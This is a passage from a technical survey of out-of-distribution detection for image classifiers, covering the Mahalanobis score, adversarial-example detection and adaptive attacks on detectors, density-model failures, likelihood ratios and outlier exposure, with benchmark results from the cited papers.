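A classifier can omit the quadratic term because it does not affect which class is most probable. The softmax therefore compares the classes without measuring how far the features are from all of them. An OOD detector needs the quadratic term to recover the density $p(h \mid c)$, which indicates whether the training images of any class had features like these.

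Since Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, Lee and colleagues argued that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian too. This is a working assumption that the derivation doesn't prove, because other feature distributions also lead to a softmax.

### The score

Fitting the Gaussians requires one pass over the $N$ training images and no retraining. With $h_i$ for the features of training image $i$, $y_i$ for its label and $N_c$ for the number of images in class $c$, the estimates are

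$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h_i, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} (h_i-\hat\mu_c)(h_i-\hat\mu_c)^\top.$$

The score of an image $x$ with features $h(x)$ is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big).$$

Half of $M(x)$ is the log density of the nearest class, up to an additive constant. The score is near zero when the features lie close to a class mean and very negative when they lie far from every class mean.

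Pooling the covariance over all classes also avoids estimating a matrix from too few images. The ResNet in these experiments has 512 features, and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from a single class would have no inverse, so the distance would be undefined.

Adding a class also takes little computation. If a detector keeps rejecting images of a new kind, the operator can label a few of them, compute their mean and update the covariance without retraining the network. Lee and colleagues tested this by starting with half the classes of CIFAR-100 and adding the rest. They plotted accuracy on the old classes against accuracy on the new ones and measured the area under the curve. Their method reached 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for a softmax layer that they retrained as the classes arrived.

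### Two points that the scores rank in opposite order

Suppose a classifier has two features and two equally common classes, with means $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$. Both classes have covariance matrix $\mathrm{diag}(4,\ 0.25)$, so each has a standard deviation of 2 along the first feature and 0.5 along the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a point to a class mean is the squared difference in each feature divided by that feature's variance, summed over the two features.

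| Features | Squared distance to $(0,0)$ | Squared distance to $(4,0)$ | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| $(0,2)$ | 16 | 20 | 0.88 |

The point $(2,0)$ lies halfway between the classes, one standard deviation from each mean. Many training images have features like these, but such images could come from either class. The point $(0,2)$ lies four standard deviations from the nearer mean. Almost no training image has such features, yet the classifier gives the nearer class a probability of 88%, because the squared distances to the two means differ by 4 and $1/(1+e^{-4/2})$ is about 0.88.

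MSP therefore ranks $(0,2)$ as more in-distribution than $(2,0)$, and the Mahalanobis score ranks them in the opposite order. In the older terminology of rejection, $(2,0)$ is ambiguous and $(0,2)$ is novel.

The formulas for $w_c$ and $b_c$ give logits of 0 for the class at $(0,0)$ and $h_1 - 2$ for the class at $(4,0)$, where $h_1$ is the first feature. Neither logit depends on the second feature, so moving from $(0,2)$ to $(0,20)$ leaves the top probability at 88%, even though it raises the squared distance from 16 to 1,600.

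### A check on the Gaussian assumption

To test the assumption, Lee and colleagues discarded the softmax layer and gave each test image the label of the nearest class mean. With a 34-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this was 94.1% accurate, compared with 93.6% for the softmax. It was less accurate than the softmax in some other cases, with 74.0% compared with 77.6% for a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, and 63.3% compared with 68.7% for an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet.

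These accuracies are good evidence that the classes form separate clusters around their means, but much weaker evidence that the detector works. Choosing the nearest mean depends only on differences between distances, and the quadratic term cancels from those differences just as it does from the softmax. A classifier can therefore be accurate even if the Gaussians poorly describe how the density of the features falls away from the means.

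### The full algorithm

Lee and colleagues added two refinements to the basic score. One is ODIN's small change to the image, here made to raise the Mahalanobis score instead of the top probability:

$$\hat x = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x M(x)\big).$$

The other refinement is to compute a score at several layers of the network. Layers inside the network produce a grid of values for each channel, so the method averages each grid to a single number and uses these averages as features. Each layer has its own class means and covariance matrix. In tests on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, scores from earlier layers often separated OOD images better than scores from the final features.

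For each test image, the complete procedure is:

1. At layer $\ell$, find the class mean nearest to the image's features.
2. Change every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the features closer to that mean.
3. Pass the changed image through the network and compute its score $M_\ell$ at that layer.
4. Repeat for the other layers and add up the weighted scores, $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$.

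Logistic regression finds the weights $\alpha_\ell$ that best separate examples labelled ID from those labelled OOD, so a layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero. The method therefore needs OOD images, or a substitute for them.

Lee and colleagues measured how much each part contributed. They used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house-number photographs from the SVHN dataset as the OOD images. The table gives the share of OOD images rejected at the usual 95% threshold.

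| Method | OOD images rejected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% | 89.9% |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 96.7% |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 54.5% | 93.9% |
| With the image change | 92.3% | 98.3% |
| With several layers | 91.5% | 98.4% |
| With both | 96.4% | 99.1% |

The basic score performs much better than MSP but much worse than ODIN. Adding either refinement alone puts it ahead of ODIN. On this pair of datasets, a large part of the method's lead came from the refinements rather than the distance formula that made it famous.

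ODIN's change to the image helps because ID images usually respond to it more strongly than OOD images do. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found the opposite for the Mahalanobis version with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD. The features of SVHN images moved further, so a very small change brought them toward the class means more than it did the CIFAR-10 features. With a larger $\varepsilon$, the SVHN features overshot, and their average distance rose steeply after reaching a minimum. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that average was far above its original value, while the CIFAR-10 average was still below where it started. In the combinations of network and dataset where ID features moved further, the change did not improve detection. A good choice of $\varepsilon$ therefore depends on how OOD images respond, which an operator usually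 can't check.

### How much depended on tuning

In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues chose $\varepsilon$ and the layer weights separately for each pair of datasets, using 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they then tested on. ODIN drew criticism for the same practice, and the Mahalanobis method has more parameters to tune because it also fits a weight for every layer.

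They recognised the problem and ran a second set of experiments on both ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, in which adversarial examples made from ID images replaced OOD images. The table shows the share of OOD images rejected with the ResNet.

| ID | OOD | MSP | ODIN, tuned on OOD images | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on OOD images | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
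|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5% | 86.6% | 40.3% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 44.7% | 72.5% | 69.6% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3% | 62.7% | 12.2% | 91.9% | 41.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 20.4% | 49.2% | 33.5% | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 18.8% | 45.6% | 31.6% | 90.9% | 56.6% |

With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset, the method detected 91.9% of SVHN's house-number images when it was tuned using SVHN, but only 41.9% when it was tuned without it.

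Lee and colleagues concluded that their method could be tuned without OOD images "while maintaining its performance". The DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 supports this conclusion, since its rejection rate on SVHN fell only from 90.8% to 89.6%, but the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 does not. The evidence for their comparison with other detectors is stronger. Under adversarial tuning, the Mahalanobis method rejected more OOD images than MSP and ODIN on all 18 combinations of network and datasets. On 15 of the 18, it also outperformed ODIN tuned with the OOD images.

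Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the detector on one OOD dataset and tested it on another. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN scenes was 98.2% after tuning on LSUN but 43.4% after tuning on SVHN house numbers, which is worse than guessing. A detector tuned on LSUN still reached 92.5% on SVHN. For classifiers trained on SVHN, the choice of tuning set hardly mattered. An operator cannot tell from the ID data in advance which of these cases applies.

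Repeating the procedure gave results that differed from the original in both directions. Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned on adversarial images, using code based on the original. Their CIFAR-10 ResNet had an AUROC of 67.5% with images of house numbers as the OOD data, compared with the 95.5% Lee and colleagues had reported. On the same OOD images, their CIFAR-100 ResNet had a higher AUROC than the original, 93.2% compared with 84.4%.

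Sjögren and Trygg (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Example Detection in Deep Neural Networks using Distance to Modelled Embedding*, removed the layer weights. They kept the class means and the image change but used only one layer, so the detector needed no labelled OOD examples. They tested it on networks for clothing images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and part-of-speech tagging. Averaged over all their tests, its area under the precision-recall curve was about 18 percentage points below that of MSP, even though they picked the best $\varepsilon$ for each test. On the clothing classifier, it failed completely to detect images of random noise. The result surprised them, and they suggested that the missing layers and weights might be one cause.

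### Why the score works at all

Kamoi and Kobayashi doubted the assumption that all classes share the same covariance. A softmax classifier compares classes through the products $w_c \cdot h$, which depend heavily on the direction of $h$. The features of each class therefore tend to stretch outward from the origin in their own direction, and classes that stretch in different directions cannot have the same covariance. When they plotted the features of a two-feature network trained on MNIST, they found this pattern, and the ellipses of the Mahalanobis distance fitted it badly. The score's good results on networks with hundreds of features had to have another explanation.

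They found the explanation by splitting the distance into parts. Principal component analysis rotates the axes of the feature space so that they line up with the directions in which the training features vary, ordered from the most variance to the least. In these coordinates, the squared distance from a mean in $d$ dimensions is

$$D^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i},$$

where $y_i$ is the deviation along direction $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features in that direction. Dividing by $\lambda_i$ magnifies deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary. A deviation of 1 adds 1 to the total if the variance is 1, and 100 if the variance is 0.01.

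For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the nine directions with the most variance contain nearly all the information about the class. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate with either all 512 directions or only those nine, but 20.5% accurate with the other 503. Those 503 directions were more useful than the top nine for detecting SVHN's images of house numbers. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.9% with all 512 directions, 94.1% with only the 503, and 88.1% with only the top nine, which is slightly below the 89.3% of the ordinary Euclidean distance.

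The two-feature example works the same way. The first feature separates the classes and varies widely, while the second varies little and has no effect on the label. At $(0,2)$, the entire squared distance of 16 comes from the second feature.

If the class directions matter so little, the class means should be unnecessary. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the separate Gaussians with a single one, fitted to all training features regardless of label, and measured the distance from its mean. The AUROC on SVHN was again 93.9%. With the image change and several layers, it was 99.10%, compared with 99.14% for the original. Across the standard pairs of datasets, the two versions performed about equally well when tuned on the OOD set being tested.

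The results of Sjögren and Trygg fit this account. Their detector, Distance to Modelled Embedding, finds the flat subspace that contains 99% of the variance of the training features and measures how far a new image's features lie from it. Differences along the high-variance directions therefore don't affect the score. This detector had the best average of the methods they tested. In their tests, a Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean also did far better than the version with class means, and about as well as MSP.

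Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis score and ODIN use different information, since ODIN depends on the classifier's confidence. They tested this by adding ODIN's score to the logistic regression's inputs. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, this raised the AUROC of a detector tuned on house numbers from 86.1% to 98.4% on LSUN scenes. For the CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC rose only from 43.4% to 51.9%, so the combination did not solve the tuning problem.

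Their detailed split into directions covers one network and one far-OOD dataset. They also found exceptions to the general pattern in networks trained to compare images by distance, some of which lacked the usual softmax layer. On these networks, the Euclidean distance sometimes outperformed the Mahalanobis distance. They advised caution with new architectures. If most of the signal comes from directions that don't affect the label, an image can be flagged for its low score even though the classifier labels it correctly.

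### Adversarial examples

Lee and colleagues wanted one detector for both OOD images and adversarial examples. They tested it on images from four attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels in a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) repeats smaller steps. DeepFool moves the image towards the nearest wrong label, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) uses optimisation to find a small change. The strongest attacks reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 ResNet from 93.7% to almost zero.

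They compared their score with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), then the leading detector of adversarial examples. LID uses the distances from an image's features to those of its nearest neighbours. For each method, they fitted one detector to examples of the attack it would be tested on and another to FGSM examples only. These are the AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 ResNet.

| Attack | LID, fitted to this attack | Mahalanobis, fitted to this attack | LID, fitted to FGSM | Mahalanobis, fitted to FGSM |
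|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| BIM | 96.3% | 99.6% | 95.4% | 98.9% |
| DeepFool | 88.5% | 91.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| CW | 82.2% | 95.8% | 77.5% | 93.9% |

When fitted to FGSM examples, the Mahalanobis detector also detected BIM and CW attacks well, but it was less effective against DeepFool. Adding ODIN's score can make detection of unseen attacks much worse, because an attack on the classifier also manipulates its confidence. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a detector to FGSM examples for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested it on BIM. Their single-Gaussian version had an AUROC of 98.1%, which fell to 9.0% when they included ODIN's score.

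Later tests on ImageNet gave more mixed results. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 post-hoc detectors against attacks on the classifier. For a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 99.95% on projected gradient descent, an attack that, like BIM, takes many small steps. Its AUROC was 52.9% on FGSM and 49.2% on DeepFool, both close to chance. The detectors that did well on FGSM in 2018 had been trained on FGSM examples. Only the Mahalanobis score and a closely related detector showed partial success, and Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 inadequate. MSP had an AUROC of 4.1% on projected gradient descent because the classifier was nearly always more confident about an attacked image than about an ordinary one.

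### Attacks on the detector

All of these attacks target only the classifier. Lorenz and colleagues treat attacks on the detector as a separate and harder test. The method already uses the gradient of the Mahalanobis distance to change images in ways that improve detection, and an attacker can use the same gradient.

Lee and colleagues included a small test of this kind. They generated images with a low Mahalanobis distance to a chosen class. The images looked like random noise and the classifier assigned them to that class, but the full detector still told them apart from CIFAR-10 images better than its competitors did. The researchers concluded that the method was robust, and argued that an attacker would struggle to obtain the class means and covariance because computing them requires information about the training data. However, they credited much of the success to the way the detector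 changes the image, which they had not accounted for in the attack.

Stronger tests contradicted that conclusion. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested the Mahalanobis score on a large vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD images. This was among the best near-OOD detectors of its time, with an AUROC of 98.0%. Changing each pixel of the OOD images by at most one brightness level out of 255 reduced the AUROC to 41.3%. When the OOD images were house numbers, it fell from 99.4% to 34.5%. MSP did worse on the CIFAR-10 images, falling from 94.3% to 27.5%.

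The size of the drop depends partly on image resolution. The transformer works on images of 384 by 384 pixels, so the system enlarges the CIFAR thumbnails, and the attack altered the enlarged versions. When Fort allowed changes only to the original 32 by 32 pixels, the AUROC stayed at 93.1%. Averaging the scores of two networks and using a 2021 variant of the Mahalanobis score each reduced the drop too, but neither eliminated it.

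The score remains a standard point of comparison. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) evaluates it alongside other detectors. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns medical scans, notes that it detects typical attacks well but remains vulnerable to attacks that adapt to the features it uses.

Borji (2026) measured the effect of such adaptation in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. The attack distorts an image heavily while the classifier keeps the correct label at nearly 100% confidence, whereas the usual kind changes an image slightly to alter its label. At the strongest distortions, five volunteers recognised fewer than one CIFAR-10 image in ten. With a ResNet-18 and thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, MSP flagged none of these images and the Mahalanobis score flagged all of them. On ordinary images of house numbers,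 MSP flagged 53% and the Mahalanobis score 70%. The advantage was smaller on a vision transformer, where the Mahalanobis score flagged 43% to 50% of the distorted images.

When Borji made the attack account for the Mahalanobis distance as well, detection on the ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 0%. The images were as distorted as before, and the classifier still gave at least 99% of them their original label. A second Mahalanobis detector, fitted to data the attack had never used, also caught none of the images, so keeping the means and covariance secret would not have helped.

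## Since 2018: density models of images and training with outliers

The Mahalanobis score models the density of a classifier's features. A more direct approach models the density of the images themselves and flags any image with low density. By 2018, neural networks could model the density of images with thousands of pixel values. Researchers call these networks deep generative models because most of them can also produce new images.

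An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. A flow such as Glow turns the image into a vector of noise through reversible steps and computes the image's density from the density of the noise. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image into a short code and can only approximate the image's density. Training raises the average log density, or log-likelihood, of the training images, so images from another source ought to score lower.

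### House numbers score higher than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found the opposite. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
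|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of one constant colour | 0.589 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The gap between the first two rows is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values. Averaged on a log scale, the model gives an SVHN house number a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a CIFAR-10 test image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores lies higher, so a few extreme images do not explain the gap. PixelCNN and a VAE had the same problem, as did Glow models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet. However, a Glow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) independently reported the same failure.

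*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUROC of 9.5% on SVHN for a later version of PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the same kind of model on more datasets and measured an AUROC of 15.8% on SVHN and about 75% on two collections of scenes. Reversing the model's score would raise the AUROC on SVHN to 84.2% but lower it to about 25% on the scenes.

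### Smooth images are easy to predict

Suppose a model has correctly learned that its training data follow a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average log density of any data with mean 0 and variance $v$ is then

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac{v}{2}.$$

The training data score −1.42 on average. Data from a different source with a variance of only 0.25 score higher, at −1.04, because they stay near the peak of the curve.

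Nalisnick and colleagues argued that SVHN relates to CIFAR-10 in this way, with about the same mean pixel values and a smaller variance. For a simplified Glow, in which the reversible steps stretch every image's surroundings by the same factor, they derived an approximate gap in average log-likelihood:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR-10}}[\log p] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

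The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels. The $\alpha$ terms depend on the network's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Since everything on the right is squared or positive, SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever weights the network learns. That fits their observations that the gap persisted throughout training and that averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left it almost unchanged. They also lowered the contrast of images by moving their pixels towards grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets. The derivation is rough. It assumes equal means and a second-order approximation, and it doesn't cover the ordinary Glow or the other kinds of model.

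Image complexity is a broader version of the same explanation. An autoregressive model can predict the next pixel of a plain background almost perfectly, so each one adds to the likelihood. In a model of Fashion-MNIST, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels. MNIST images are mostly black. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues therefore proposed correcting the likelihood for each image's complexity, which requires no second model.

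### Typical sets

A density can be highest where almost no data lie. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin, but nearly all its samples lie close to a shell of radius $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. The density at the origin is $e^{1536}$ times the density on the shell, but the region near the shell has so much more volume that it still holds nearly all the probability. Points in this region make up the typical set. A point at the origin lies far outside it and would be an extremely unusual sample.

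On this account, a detector should flag an image if its likelihood is too far above or below the usual value. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes such tests, along with a rival explanation that the failures come from errors in the fitted models and have little to do with typical sets.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that "typical" depends on what the detector measures. The origin is very atypical in its distance from the centre, but typical in the average of its 3,072 coordinates, because samples from the Gaussian also have an average near zero. Somebody has to choose the measurement, because the ID data alone don't determine which one will reveal the OOD images.

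### Density depends on the coordinates

Let $x$ be a number drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 throughout that range. Recording $y = x^2$ instead loses no information, but the density of $y$ is $1/(2\sqrt{y})$. The point $x = 0.1$ becomes $y = 0.01$ with a density of 5, and $x = 0.9$ becomes $y = 0.81$ with a density of 0.56. The densities of two equally likely points now differ ninefold because of how the points were recorded. Image formats involve choices like this, for example in how they encode brightness.

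Li and colleagues point out that the probability of an input being OOD does not have this defect. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{OOD} \mid x) \propto \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

and a change of coordinates multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. A model of the ID images supplies only the denominator.

A more accurate density model is not necessarily a better detector. In one example, ID data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, OOD data follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. Using the true ID density as the score gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, whose mean lies far to the left of all the data, gives about 92%. Its density falls steadily from left to right across the data, so the OOD data, which lie further right, tend to get lower scores.

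They found the same conflict in trained models. They fitted the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, then gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix. As they did so, the model fit the ID features less well but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the standard 1,000. (Kamoi and Kobayashi had found that the fitted covariance worked better than Euclidean distance, but on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, a far-OOD case.) With flows trained on celebrity faces, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images eventually fell as the likelihood of the faces improved.

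Learning fine detail can itself make a density model worse at detecting outliers. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and the other half show cats of ten breeds. A model that learns how common each breed is gives a dog breed a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed. Every dog then looks like an outlier because of its low likelihood, which doesn't help someone who wants to detect photographs of furniture.

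### Likelihood ratios

Ren and colleagues came to ratios from genetics. They wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that a classifier had never seen, and found that a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on its proportion of the bases G and C, which says little about whether the species is known. They proposed dividing out such background statistics with a second model:

$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) = \log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}.$$

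Here $p_\theta$ is the ordinary model of the ID data, and $p_{\theta_0}$ is a background model with the same architecture. To train the background model, they replaced a random 10% to 20% of each input's values, which destroys the shapes and leaves the overall statistics roughly intact. If an input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a meaningful part $x_S$ that are independent, each likelihood is a product of two factors. If both models describe the background equally well, the background factors cancel:

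$$\mathrm{LLR}(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x_S) - \log p_{\theta_0}(x_S).$$

A low ratio marks the input as OOD. The ratio also removes the dependence on coordinates.

| ID | OOD | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 8.9% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.5% | 93.0% |
| Known bacteria | Bacteria discovered later | 62.6% | 75.5% |

Pixel-by-pixel maps of the clothing and digit images supported the explanation, showing that background pixels dominated the likelihood while the ratio depended mainly on the object. The DNA result is more sobering, because the unknown bacteria are closely related to the known ones.

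Ren and colleagues chose the background model's settings using OOD data, though not the data they tested on. For CIFAR-10, they used greyscale copies of its images. Serrà and colleagues add that both models must capture the background equally well, which is hard to guarantee. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), the method's main limitation is still the need to identify the background statistics and then model them.

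*Resultant* (2024) works out when the ratio helps. Compared with plain likelihood, it changes the gap between the average ID score and the average OOD score by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log p_{\theta_0}(x)].$$

This term is positive only if the background model gives OOD images a higher likelihood than in-distribution images, as it would for smooth images such as pictures of house numbers. The term can be negative for OOD images that are busier than the training data, in which case the correction narrows the gap.

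### Reconstruction error and one-class methods

Other detectors score an image by its reconstruction error instead of its density. An autoencoder compresses an image $x$ into a short code and rebuilds an image $\hat{x}$ from it, and the score is $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. A network trained only on ID images should rebuild ID images well and others badly. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists VAEs and diffusion models among the networks that researchers use this way. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, so the detector adds noise to an image and measures how well the model restores it.

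A network can accurately restore images it has never seen. Li and colleagues found that the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, often did so with pictures of textures. When they used its training loss as a score, it failed to detect the textures as out-of-distribution but worked decently on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals.

One-class methods learn a boundary around normal data, as the one-class support vector machine did in 1999. Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this with a neural network $\phi$. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, it minimises

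$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2,$$

which pulls the training images towards a fixed point $c$. The score of a new image is its distance from $c$. The network could cheat by sending every possible image to $c$, so Ruff and colleagues removed the constant offsets from its layers and restricted the choice of $c$ to make that harder. The method doesn't use class labels, so it gives up the information that helps a classifier separate one kind of object from another.

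In defect inspection there are often no classes to separate. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of listening for faults in industrial machines. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but faults are rare and a varied set of them is hard to collect. Visual inspection of parts on an assembly line poses the same problem. Normal parts look nearly identical and the inspector wants to find small differences in appearance, so sensitivity to low-level detail becomes an advantage. An autoencoder's pixel-by-pixel error can also show where a part differs from its reconstruction.

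### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues took another route and trained the classifier on examples of what to reject. Their method, Outlier Exposure, adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big].$$

The first term decreases as the classifier gives the correct class a higher probability. The second is smallest when the classifier gives an outlier the same probability for all $K$ classes. With three classes, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give a loss of 3.08, while equal probabilities give 1.10. After training, the detector is plain MSP.

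They fine-tuned trained classifiers for ten more passes through the training data, with $\lambda = 0.5$. For the CIFAR and SVHN classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web thumbnails, excluding images that also appear in CIFAR. For larger images, they used ImageNet's roughly 22,000 classes without the standard 1,000. They did not tune the method on the OOD datasets used for testing. The table gives averages over those datasets, with one OOD image for every five ID images.

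| ID | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, with outliers | AUPR, MSP | AUPR, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 98.0% | 100.0% | 91.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 59.2% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 30.1% | 58.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 27.2% | 79.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 33.1% | 71.0% |

Training with outliers also partly fixed density models. Hendrycks and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ to give outliers a much lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, and its AUROC for detecting SVHN images rose from 15.8% to 75.8%. For CIFAR-100 images, it rose only from 52.4% to 68.5%.

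### Which outliers work

Detection depends heavily on the choice of training outliers. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and failed to detect new kinds of outlier. Images from a generative network trained to imitate borderline examples raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training with real photographs raised it to 97.2%. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUPR of 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and 85.1% with thirty, and adding more classes made almost no difference. Training with 50,000 of the 80 million thumbnails worked nearly as well as using the whole collection.

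They concluded that the training outliers need not resemble the OOD images seen at test time. Their best evidence is the SVHN classifier, which was trained with natural photographs as outliers and then got better at rejecting emojis and street-sign letters. That task was already easy, though, since the classifier's AUROC was 98% before it was trained with outliers. Training outliers can also be too easy, in which case the network may learn only a superficial cue that separates them from the ID data.

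Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using images from 597 ImageNet classes as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets with new classes but not on MNIST, whose white digits on black look nothing like the outliers. The bigger drawback was lower classification accuracy, which fell by over 10% with outlier exposure on blurred, noisy and otherwise altered images of the known classes, and on photographs of those classes from other collections. Training a network to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar images can also make it worse at classifying known objects in unusual conditions, such as a dog in fog. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how often the system will encounter such conditions.

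Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report newer results in *AOE* on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, also with a ResNet-18. They argue that the original loss erases useful resemblances. If the known classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but the loss pushes all three probabilities towards a third. Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), softens the classifier's own prediction with a temperature learned during training and uses the result as the target. The table shows AUROC. The "Added class" method puts outliers in their own class, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

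| ID | OOD | MSP | Outlier Exposure | Added class | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 81.4% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 83.3% | 84.5% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 90.1% | 88.2% | 89.8% | 89.2% |

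On CIFAR the gains are large, especially for near-OOD images. This may be partly because the CIFAR outliers come from the same family of downsized ImageNet photographs as one of the two near-OOD test sets, although the classes do not overlap. On ImageNet-200, where the outliers are the other 800 ImageNet classes, outlier exposure hardly helps with near-OOD images, and every outlier method in the comparison has a lower far-OOD AUROC than MSP. LogitNorm, which changes the training loss and uses no outliers, reaches a far-OOD AUROC of 93.3%.

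The two studies disagree about how much accuracy falls on ID images. Li and colleagues report a significant loss, while Wan and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. Wan and colleagues did not report accuracy under covariate shift, so their results do not rebut the more serious claim that it falls there too.

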